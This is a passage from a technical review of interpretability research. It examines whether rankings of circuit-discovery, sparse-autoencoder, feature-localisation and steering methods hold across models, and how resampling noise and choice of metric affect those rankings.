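The leading circuit methods differ by 0.01 to 0.02, which is no more than their scores could plausibly change in a rerun on new data. The gaps between leading and weak methods are often more than ten times as large, and most of those gaps persist.

Arad and colleagues list benchmark scores without uncertainty intervals. When one method beats another in GPT-2 but loses to it in Qwen, the ranking may depend on the model. It may also depend on which sentences the researchers happened to use, in which case either ranking could reverse if the same model were tested on new sentences.

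### Rerunning a method on resampled data

Méloux and colleagues measured this spread for the EAP family in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Besides IOI, they used subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb, and Greater-Than, where it has to complete a phrase like "lasted from the year 1352 to the year 13" with a later year. For their main test, the bootstrap, they resampled the dataset with replacement, so that some sentences repeated and others dropped out, and then reran the whole method.

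Two circuits from bootstrapped data shared, on average, 56% of the edges that appeared in either. The figure was 79% with freshly generated datasets and 80% with paraphrased prompts. Oddly, resampling the same data changed the circuits more than generating new data did. The IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B also disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap runs, but on only 15% with fresh datasets. The duplicated sentences that bootstrapping produces seem unlikely to cause so large a difference on their own. The two sets of runs may have differed in some other way. If so, 56% overstates the noise from sampling.

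Some of the instability exists even without approximation. In GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact patching effect of every edge on individual inputs. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was typically about half its mean. With EAP's approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over many sentences reduces this noise. With 100 sentences, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. That would be accurate enough for estimating one edge's importance. But building a circuit requires a cutoff, and when many edges score within a few percent of it, small errors change which ones are included. Circuits for the same task tend to draw on the same few hundred edges. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits from GPT-2 Small, found with many different settings, only 464 of the 32,491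 possible edges ever appeared.

The exact analysis covers only GPT-2 Small on IOI and Greater-Than, because it takes so much compute, and the circuit analysis covers only EAP and its variants. Méloux and colleagues argue that any method that averages noisy scores and then applies a cutoff will have the same problem.

For a ranking, how much the scores vary matters more than how much the edges vary. Méloux and colleagues score a circuit by its error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full model's. The table shows four estimators in the instruction-tuned Llama, with otherwise identical settings. The last row is the standard deviation of EAP-IG's error across bootstrap resamples of the data.

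| Estimator | Greater-Than | IOI | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Average of the slopes at the two inputs | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Bootstrap standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The estimators differ by at most 0.01, so this experiment cannot rank them. The comparison isn't very demanding, though, because the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and got most inputs wrong. Larger circuits might separate the methods better. Replacing the rest of the model with averages for each position in the sentence did make a clear difference, raising the error on Greater-Than to 0.41, more than eight standard deviations above the usual 0.20.

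The spread also depends on the model. On IOI, the standard deviation was 0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.05 in both Llama models. A gap that is just large enough to trust in GPT-2 may therefore be too small to trust in Llama.

### Different circuits, same performance

Unstable circuits can still have stable scores. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC, the method that tests edges one at a time, to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task they used, the model reads a sequence of random words, some filler and then the start of the same sequence again, and has to produce the next word in the sequence. They used four bands of word frequency and a mixed control, and ran each extraction three times with different words.

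In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three extractions. Yet when Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on the sequences from another extraction, it was 0.990 to 1.017 times as accurate as on its own sequences, depending on the model. Edges shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the performance in every model above 70 million parameters. ACDC seems to select among many interchangeable routes, so a low overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that either is wrong.

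In the same experiments, one gap between methods is much too large to be noise. In the four larger models, ACDC circuits averaged 0.88 to 0.96 accuracy. EAP-IG circuits of the same size averaged 0.02 to 0.15, and they needed two to five times as many edges to reach half the full model's accuracy. Seth and colleagues found the opposite order in GPT-2 Small, where ACDC had the lowest faithfulness of six methods.

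Differences in procedure might explain this reversal, but resampling could not. Seth and colleagues gave every method a fixed budget of nodes, which suits ACDC poorly. Makou and colleagues kept the highest-scoring EAP-IG edges even if they did not connect, whereas the benchmark's greedy procedure builds a connected circuit. Makou and colleagues also counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's first choice, a stricter measure than logit difference.

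In some cases, the choice of which edges to keep when scoring a circuit matters even more than the method. Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five conditions in two ways. They kept either exactly those edges or every outgoing edge of any component with at least one outgoing edge among them. In Pythia-1.4B, the second way raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. Two papers that make this choice differently could report very different scores for the same circuit.

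### Reducing the noise with a better estimate

Some of the variation comes from the estimator, and a better one can remove it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when new sentences are drawn from the same source. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the sentences are reworded. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's score varies from sentence to sentence.

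Their method, CEAP, targets the first kind. With $K$ steps between the two inputs and a slope $g_k$ at each step, EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in the activation $a$. CEAP multiplies each slope by the change that happens at that step, a quantity called conductance:

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

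EAP-IG and CEAP agree if the activation changes at a constant rate. In an example from Wu and colleagues' proof, one edge's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps, while the slope is 1, 0 and 1. The true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67, but EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 1.11. A second edge's activation rises by 1 at each step with a constant slope of 1/3, so the true effect and the EAP-IG score are both 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge above the second, although the second has the larger effect. CEAP gets both effects right.

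Wu and colleagues compared CEAP and EAP-IG on four samples of 1,000 sentences each, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits generally overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, so CEAP would rank level or ahead on repeatability. They were not consistently more faithful, so a ranking by faithfulness would not separate the two methods. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP's circuits were more faithful on nearly all sentence patterns for subject-verb agreement, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. Both methods used 200 steps, whereas Hanna and colleagues used five, so the size of CEAP's advantage at ordinary settings is unclear.

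### New wording can bring in a different circuit

CEAP does not remove the variance caused by rephrasing, because much of it comes from the model. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that posed the same task in different templates, or sentence patterns. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

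A circuit found on one template can make the model favour the wrong answer on another. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on "The teachers the parent". On the second sentence, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. With the circuit from the first sentence, the wrong form's probability was 0.22 higher.

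This seems to conflict with the 80% overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts, probably because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences. An average over a mixture of templates can be stable even if no single template uses the average circuit. A benchmark's mix of templates may therefore also influence which method ranks first, and resampling sentences within that mix would not reveal this influence.

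### How averaging can reverse a ranking

Faithfulness is a ratio, and it becomes erratic when its denominator, the full model's effect, is close to zero. Wu and colleagues report that, on one sentence, a circuit with 31 edges missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, while some larger circuits missed it by about 80. They attribute most such extreme values to the small denominator, not to missing edges.

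The choice of average then matters a lot. Suppose a test has two sentences, the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one and 0.1 on the other, and an empty circuit scores zero on both.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Mean of the two errors | Error of the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Method A's circuit | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Method B's circuit | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

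Averaging the two errors puts B far ahead, because A's small miss on the second sentence counts as an error of 4, but dividing the totals puts A ahead. Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the totals, which gives less weight to sentences on which the model has hardly any preference. This also matches how these methods find circuits, since they average edge scores over sentences without first dividing by the model's effect.

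### Faithful to the task, or to every task?

A circuit can also perform well because it contains parts that the model needs for almost anything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They defined a task's circuit as the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the task's 1,000 examples.

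Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is measured by how much accuracy a task loses when its circuit's activations are set to zero. The specificity gap is that loss minus the average loss from zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks instead.

| Units in the circuit | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
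|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent but hardly specific to a task. Removing another task's EAP-IG circuit did about as much damage to performance as removing the task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons were specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

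The choice of method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. In the two Gemma models, over 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLPs, so EAP-IG may tend to select MLPs largely regardless of the task.

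A method could therefore score well by finding general-purpose components. This risk is greater when researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero than in the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, which replaces those activations with ones from a very similar sentence, so general processing of grammar or format largely continues outside the circuit. Li and Subramani removed circuits by setting them to zero or, in a second test, to an average. It would be worth checking whether their result holds with counterfactual activations like the benchmark's, because the benchmark's scores don't penalize a circuit that serves every task.

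### Which gaps are large enough?

The measurements by Méloux and colleagues give a rough threshold for how large a gap between the benchmark's scores must be to exceed noise. Their largest standard deviation was 0.05. If the benchmark's scores vary as much, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, and a gap would have to reach about 0.14 to equal two standard deviations. The threshold is rough because they measured circuit error, while the benchmark uses CMD. It is probably too strict for scores near zero, which have little room to vary, and for methods that share the same sentences, since some of the noise cancels.

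| CMD comparison | Scores | Gap | Test examples | Larger than the bar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2: parallel ensemble and EAP-IG-inputs | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.01 | 1,000 | No |
| MCQA, Qwen: hybrid ensemble and EAP-IG-activations | 0.04, 0.05 | 0.01 | 50 | No |
| ARC Challenge, Llama: EAP and EAP-IG-inputs | 0.18, 0.22 | 0.04 | 586 | No |
| ARC Easy, Llama: EAP and EAP-IG-activations | 0.11, 0.30 | 0.19 | 1,188 | Yes |
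| IOI, GPT-2: EAP with counterfactual and with mean replacement | 0.03, 0.29 | 0.26 | 1,000 | Yes |
| IOI, Llama: EAP and NAP | 0.01, 0.29 | 0.28 | 1,000 | Yes |

The weakness of node methods, as measured by CMD, is larger than the noise threshold, and so is the drop in EAP-IG-activations on science questions in Llama. Plain EAP's lead over EAP-IG-inputs in the same model is not. Exact patching's sharp drop in Qwen is also far above the threshold, but the threshold does not account for the smaller sample that Mueller and colleagues used for that method.

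MCQA scores need extra caution. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 50 questions has about 4.5 times the error of one with 1,000. For EAP-IG-inputs in Qwen, Arad and colleagues report a score of 0.08, while Mondorf and colleagues report 0.05. This gap of 0.03 for a single method is as large as many of the differences between methods on this task.

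Relevance patching's ranking, for example, rests on small differences in CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that it has the best CMD in Llama on three of five task sets, but two of these are ties at 0.01 and 0.00, and on the third it leads plain EAP by 0.03. The scores are given without a measure of spread, and those for relevance patching come from whichever of its variants did best. Averaged over all five task sets, relevance patching and plain EAP both score 0.08.

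### Putting an interval on a rank

A bootstrap can replace the rough bar with an interval for each method's rank. Suppose three methods have the following errors on four test prompts, and each method's score is its average error.

| Method | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2 |
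| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 3 |

1. Draw four prompts at random with replacement, for example prompts 1, 4, 4 and 2.
2. Average each method's errors over those same four prompts. Here A scores 0.04, B 0.03 and C 0.325.
3. Rank the methods. B is now first.
4. Repeat many times and record the range that contains the middle 95% of each method's ranks.

Four prompts give only 256 equally likely draws, so we can compute the result exactly. A beats B when prompt 4 comes up at most once, which happens in 189 draws (74%). C is last in every draw. The 95% intervals for rank are therefore 1 to 2 for both A and B, and 3 for C, so the data support ranking A and B above C but not ranking A above B.

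If A and B compared in exactly the same way in a second model, and new samples behaved like these draws, their ranking would still appear to differ between the two models 39% of the time (2 × 0.74 × 0.26). A reversal should count as real only if A beats B in nearly all draws in one model and loses to it in nearly all draws in the other.

This example resamples only the test prompts, which takes almost no extra compute because the circuits stay the same. A full analysis would also resample the data used to find the circuits and rerun every method each time. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples for judging a circuit's stability, and the same runs could be used to rank the methods. Nikankin and colleagues bootstrap edge scores, but they do so to choose edges within one method. Because circuits depend so much on wording, it would also make sense to resample whole templates instead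 of single sentences.

Gradient methods are fast enough to rerun a hundred times, but the slower methods often aren't. Makou and colleagues' extraction pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits, and exact edge patching takes a lot of compute even in GPT-2 Small. The methods whose ranks change most between GPT-2 and Qwen are therefore among the hardest to rerun often enough for a reliable interval.

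## Do rankings of feature-finding methods carry over between models?

The largest gaps between feature-finding methods hold across the models researchers have compared, but the ranking of SAE designs is less stable. DAS, which starts from a researcher's hypothesis about what the model computes, beats unsupervised methods in both Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Among SAEs, the Matryoshka design leads on a test of concept separation in Gemma-2 2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

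### How SAEs learn features

An SAE reads an activation vector $x$, turns it into a longer list of feature strengths $z$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e) \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, and the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions weighted by their strengths, plus a constant. Training lowers the loss $L$, whose first term is the reconstruction error and whose second term is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. A large SAE for Gemma-2 2B has about 65,000 features for a vector of 2,304 numbers, and typically 20 to 200 features are active on a given token.

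This original design, the ReLU SAE, has a side effect. If one feature of strength 5 accounts for the whole activation and $\lambda$ is 1, the loss $(5 - z)^2 + z$ is lowest at 4.5, so the SAE underestimates the feature. Later designs limit the number of active features more directly:

- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit on average over a batch. With $k = 2$ and two tokens whose strengths are (9, 7, 6, 1) and (5, 1, 0, 0), TopK keeps 9 and 7 on the first token and 5 and 1 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 9, 7, 6 and 5.
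- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and ignores anything below it.

Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so the word "pig" could activate both a "pig" and a "mammal" feature. An SAE can activate fewer features by learning a "mammal" feature that fires on every mammal except pigs, but that feature misleads anyone interpreting it. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, for example from its first 2,048 features, its first 8,192 and all 32,768. The smallest group has little room for specific concepts like "pig", so its general features have to cover them.

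### How DAS finds a direction

For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues hypothesize that a model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer to the original question is D, the last of four options labelled A to D. In the counterfactual question, the right answer is X, the second of four options labelled W to Z. Copying the position from the counterfactual into the original should make the model answer B, while copying the answer letter should make it answer X.

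DAS searches for directions that have the predicted effect when copied. If $h$ is the original activation, $h'$ the counterfactual one, and the rows of $R$ are directions of length one at right angles to each other, the altered activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R^\top R\,(h' - h)$$

This replaces only the part of $h$ that lies along the chosen directions. Training starts from random directions and adjusts $R$ so that the model's output with the altered activation matches the prediction as often as possible. The final score is the percentage of test pairs on which the output matches the prediction.

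Mueller and colleagues compare DAS with four simpler methods. Three learn a mask that selects which units to copy, and they differ in whether the units are raw activation dimensions, principal components or SAE features. The fourth copies the whole activation vector. The mask methods train on the same hypothesis as DAS, but they can only select existing units, whereas DAS can learn new directions.

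### A lead that holds in Gemma and Llama

The RAVEL task tests whether a method can change one fact about a city and leave the others intact, such as moving Paris to another continent without changing its language. The table gives scores, averaged over layers, on RAVEL, on multiple-choice questions about colours (MCQA) and on the carried digit in two-digit addition. Each cell lists the score for Gemma-2 2B, then the score for Llama-3.1 8B.

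| Method | RAVEL continent | RAVEL country | RAVEL language | MCQA position | MCQA answer | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 / 75 | 57 / 58 | 62 / 63 | 77 / 77 | 95 / 94 | 31 / 54 |
| Raw dimensions | 66 / 68 | 53 / 53 | 54 / 58 | 63 / 66 | 84 / 86 | 33 / 47 |
| Principal components | 63 / 62 | 47 / 48 | 50 / 53 | 52 / 53 | 57 / 65 | 32 / 37 |
| SAE features | 64 / 64 | 49 / 50 | 53 / 55 | 51 / 58 | 73 / 80 | 32 / 38 |
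| Whole vector | 48 / 53 | 49 / 47 | 45 / 47 | 44 / 46 | 61 / 77 | 29 / 35 |
| Rho, Gemma and Llama | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Apart from the carried digit, the two rankings are nearly identical, and DAS and raw dimensions always take the first two places. The few methods that swap places lower down are one or two points apart in Gemma, which is too little to mean much. On easy science questions (ARC Easy), the methods rank in the same order in both models for both variables. DAS also leads on both MCQA variables in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where no SAE was tested.

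Raw dimensions score 1 to 14 points higher than SAE features in all sixteen comparisons, which cover eight variables (counting ARC Easy) in each of two models. The two models' SAEs come from different projects, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so one badly trained set cannot explain the result.

On the MCQA answer in Gemma, DAS leads only when scores are averaged over layers. If each method is scored at its best layer, copying the whole vector scores 100 and DAS scores 97. This is probably because the last token position holds little besides the answer in late layers, so copying everything there works without isolating the answer. On position and the RAVEL attributes, where a method has to separate one variable from others, DAS leads by either measure.

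### The exception, and what a higher score would prove

On the carried digit, DAS drops from first place in Llama to fourth in Gemma. This is weak evidence of a real reversal. All five methods score within four points of one another in Gemma, and Mueller and colleagues describe those results as at chance, which means that no method found the variable and their order is arbitrary.

They suggest that the models differ because Llama reads a multi-digit number as one token while Gemma reads each digit separately. It is also possible that neither model has a carry variable, or that the variable exists but does not lie along straight directions, in which case every method in the table would miss it.

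The 2025 shared task tested more flexible methods. Arad and colleagues describe two entries from one team that add non-linear steps to DAS during training. The simpler one passes the features through a tanh function, and the other also adds a small neural network. In Llama, the simpler version raised the RAVEL scores from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. On the carried digit it scored 53, against 54 for DAS. The team did not enter results for Gemma, so it is unclear from this competition whether the new methods also outrank DAS there.

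Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible method can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not use. Such a method could consistently rank first across models because it builds the variable itself. A useful control would be to run the same methods on a model with random weights, where a high score could not reflect a learned algorithm.

### Matryoshka's missing lead in Pythia

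In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-160M and scored them on eight metrics. They used the same data in the same order for every SAE, which makes the designs unusually easy to compare.

One of the metrics is spurious correlation removal (SCR), which measures whether an SAE keeps two concepts in separate features:

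1. Train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it also learns to rely on gender.
2. Find the features most closely tied to gender and set them to zero. The main results use 20 features.
3. Test the classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses.

SCR is the share of the lost accuracy that removing the features restores. Suppose the biased classifier gets 60% right on the balanced set, and one trained without the bias gets 95%. If removing the features raises the biased classifier to 74%, it restores 14 of the 35 lost percentage points, so SCR is 0.40.

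In Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs had the best SCR in the usual range of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues reported a 30% to 40% advantage for hierarchical designs on SCR and absorption. The SCR advantage did not appear in Pythia, although trends in reconstruction quality were similar in both models.

They attribute this to the smaller model's abilities. SCR depends on a model representing concepts like gender and profession robustly, and Pythia-160M probably represents them more weakly. If so, Matryoshka may still be the better design for Pythia-160M, and SCR may be unable to detect it.

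Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on SCR and on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept. The SAEs for the random copy did about as well as raw activation values, or worse. But a model with no learned concepts is an extreme case, and Pythia-160M is a trained model. A more direct check would be to compare the unbiased classifier's accuracy in Pythia-160M and in Gemma, which the SCR procedure already measures. If the accuracies were similar, weak concepts would be a poor explanation.

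The two models also differ in family and training data, and their SAEs use activations from different layers. Dictionary size, the number of features in an SAE, is a less likely cause. Larger dictionaries favoured Matryoshka in Gemma, and an SAE with 65,000 features is about three times as large relative to Pythia's activations as to Gemma's. If relative size mattered, Matryoshka would probably have a bigger lead in Pythia.

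### Metric, sparsity and dictionary size

The order of SAE designs also changes within Gemma. With fewer than 100 active features per token, BatchTopK reconstructs activations best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated (which separates the choice of features from their strengths), Matryoshka, P-Annealing (which changes the sparsity penalty during training) and ReLU. Matryoshka ranks fifth on this list but leads on five of the eight metrics when 40 to 200 features are active. Above 200, it often loses that lead. ReLU SAEs rank last in reconstruction but are the best at recognising a concept from a single feature when they have 65,000 features and more than 200 are active.

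The choice of sparsity level can affect results even when the true features are known. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthetic test with 128 true features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them at $k = 20$ but only 23.4% at $k = 50$. A comparison at one sparsity level could therefore make the same design look very good or very poor, depending on the level chosen.

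Increasing the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 features improves reconstruction for every design but lowers SCR for most of them, while Matryoshka's SCR generally rises. Karvonen and colleagues think larger dictionaries split concepts into narrower features, so removing 20 features no longer removes the concept.

The effects of dictionary size, and so the rankings of sizes, can carry over between models of one family. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2 2B and 9B, larger dictionaries gave better reconstruction and more interpretable features but worse SCR and more absorption. These SAEs all use the JumpReLU design, so the result doesn't show whether rankings of designs are also stable.

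### How much of the change survives an audit?

A year later, SAEBench co-author Chanin (2026) tested whether the benchmark's metrics are reliable enough for such comparisons in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin first scored the same Gemma SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation $s$, so the multiplier for 95% confidence is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. Both scores are noisy, which adds a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the scores of two SAEs must differ by at least $2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$ to be distinguished at that confidence level.

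| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

Rerun noise alone probably doesn't explain why Matryoshka's lead is missing in Pythia-160M. With 20 features removed, the Gemma SAE had an SCR of 0.263, so a 30% advantage would be about 0.08, which is above the minimum reliable difference of 0.03. Chanin did not measure the noise in Pythia-160M, but he did in GPT-2 Small, which is about the same size. An SAE there scored 0.181 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a 30% advantage would be about 0.05, roughly three times the minimum reliable difference of 0.016. If Pythia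 behaves similarly, an advantage of that size should be visible.

A bigger concern is that SCR can fall as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them during training. With 10 features removed, the SCR of the two BatchTopK SAEs fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. With 500 removed, SCR fell for all four SAEs. Chanin thinks this suggests the metric is faulty, since training should improve an SAE.

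The fall in BatchTopK's SCR may instead reflect a real decline in its features. Longer training may make the SAE split and absorb more concepts, which would make its features worse at separating them. Under either explanation, the gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka depends on when training stops, so a single comparison after 500 million tokens, as in SAEBench, does not establish how large the gap is.

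SCR can still distinguish very different SAEs. The spread between Chanin's four SAEs was 3.5 to 3.9 times the fluctuation between checkpoints with 2 to 20 features removed, but only 1.5 times with 50 or more removed. Some of that spread may come from differences in sparsity rather than design, because each design had one SAE with 50 active features and one with 100, and each SAE was trained only once.

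Training seeds matter more when the SAEs are similar. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka, which differ in how many nested groups they use at each step, from three seeds each. By SCR with 10 features removed, a different variant scored best for each seed. This would happen 38% of the time by chance, so it is weak evidence on its own. The choice of variant also accounted for only 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 45% for the seed and 46% for the checkpoint, so a ranking based on one run of each variant would mostly reflect differences between seeds.

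The metrics also agree less about similar SAEs. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for a set of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, but 0.08 for a set of four Matryoshka variants. Even 0.44 is modest, and both numbers are imprecise because each set has only four SAEs. Still, they suggest that rankings can be expected to hold across metrics only when the SAE designs are very different.

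The most relevant part of the audit for Pythia may be a test on artificial activations, where the true features are known. With 10 features removed, the correlation between SCR and SAE quality was 0.65. When Chanin changed how often and how strongly the true features fire, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. The altered versions had only five trained SAEs each, so these values are rough, but they suggest that SCR may be a good measure in one model and a poor one in another. A perfect set of features also scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

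Matryoshka's lead in Gemma therefore looks real, especially as it also appears on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. The lack of a measured SCR advantage in Pythia also seems to be more than rerun noise. This doesn't prove that Matryoshka separates concepts no better than other designs in Pythia, because the SCR metric itself could behave differently there. Even if the SCR results are accurate, no other design clearly leads in Pythia, so the ranking doesn't fully reverse.

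Better metrics could help settle this, but not all of them are available for Pythia. SAEBench's version of RAVEL, for example, works only with Gemma-2 2B. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict when it fires, but *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the scoring pipeline dominate the variance of the scores. It examined BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs from SAEBench's Pythia-160M set. Sparse probing on 113 datasets seems the best option. It was the most reliable metric in Chanin's audit apart from reconstruction, and it takes only 5 to 15 minutes per SAE once the activations are stored. However, it ignores decoder directions, so it would test only whether the right features fire.

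### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Those 113 datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether SAEs help with the practical task of probing. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts something about the text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. The researchers compared probes trained on up to 128 selected SAE features with ordinary probes, including logistic regression and small neural networks, trained on the full activations.

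Their main comparison imitates a researcher who tries every probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data. In Gemma-2 9B, adding SAE probes changed the choice on 14 of the 113 datasets and slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help on average when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, logistic regression on the full activations generally did better than SAE probes.

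Kantamneni and colleagues report that their core results replicate in Llama-3.1 8B, with TopK SAEs instead of the JumpReLU SAEs they used for Gemma. The ranking therefore held across a change in both model family and SAE design, though the two models are about the same size. This ranking is based on averages, and SAE probes sometimes win on individual datasets, so it is less stable across tasks than across these two models.

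The choice of baseline can also determine which method ranks higher. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to another study of Gemma in which SAE classifiers beat probes that read only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs that combined information from all tokens lost much of their apparent advantage when ordinary probes did the same.

Even the comparison between SAE features and raw dimensions depends on how many units a method may use. Raw dimensions always did better in the tests by Mueller and colleagues, where a mask could select any number of units. But SAE features do better in the same model, Gemma-2 2B, when a probe may read only one unit. Karvonen and colleagues give an accuracy of 0.65 for the best single raw dimension, while two standard SAEs in Chanin's audit reach 0.72 and 0.76 on the same kind of test. An SAE gathers more of a concept into one feature, which helps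 someone inspecting features one by one, but it loses some of the information in the full activation.

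## Do rankings of steering methods change with the model and the behaviour?

Steering methods rank in broadly the same order in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, although the order of the strongest methods can change. Steering works better than prompting for some behaviours but much worse for others. A method's score also depends heavily on how researchers set it up, so rankings from different papers are hard to compare.

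### How a steering vector works

To make a steering vector, researchers run a model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as requests for polite answers and requests for rude ones, and record the activations at one layer. The vector $v$ is the average activation on the polite set minus the average on the rude set. While the model writes, they add a multiple of $v$ to each activation $h$ at that layer:

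$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then $v$ is (2, −1), and a strength $\alpha$ of 0.5 turns an activation of (0, 4) into (1, 3.5). Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that as strength increased in Llama 3.1 8B, the target behaviour peaked at a moderate strength and then faded, while coherence fell throughout.

Researchers use steering to test whether a method has found something causal. A classifier can detect a concept in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information, but if adding a direction reliably makes the text more polite, the direction affects the output. This still doesn't prove that the model normally produces politeness that way, because strong steering can have effects that never arise in ordinary use.

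### AxBench: a stable order in two sizes of Gemma

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks at two layers each of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. In concept detection, a method has to recognise passages that contain a concept, and the score is the area under the ROC curve. In steering, the model has to follow an instruction unrelated to the concept while bringing the concept into its answer. A judge model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

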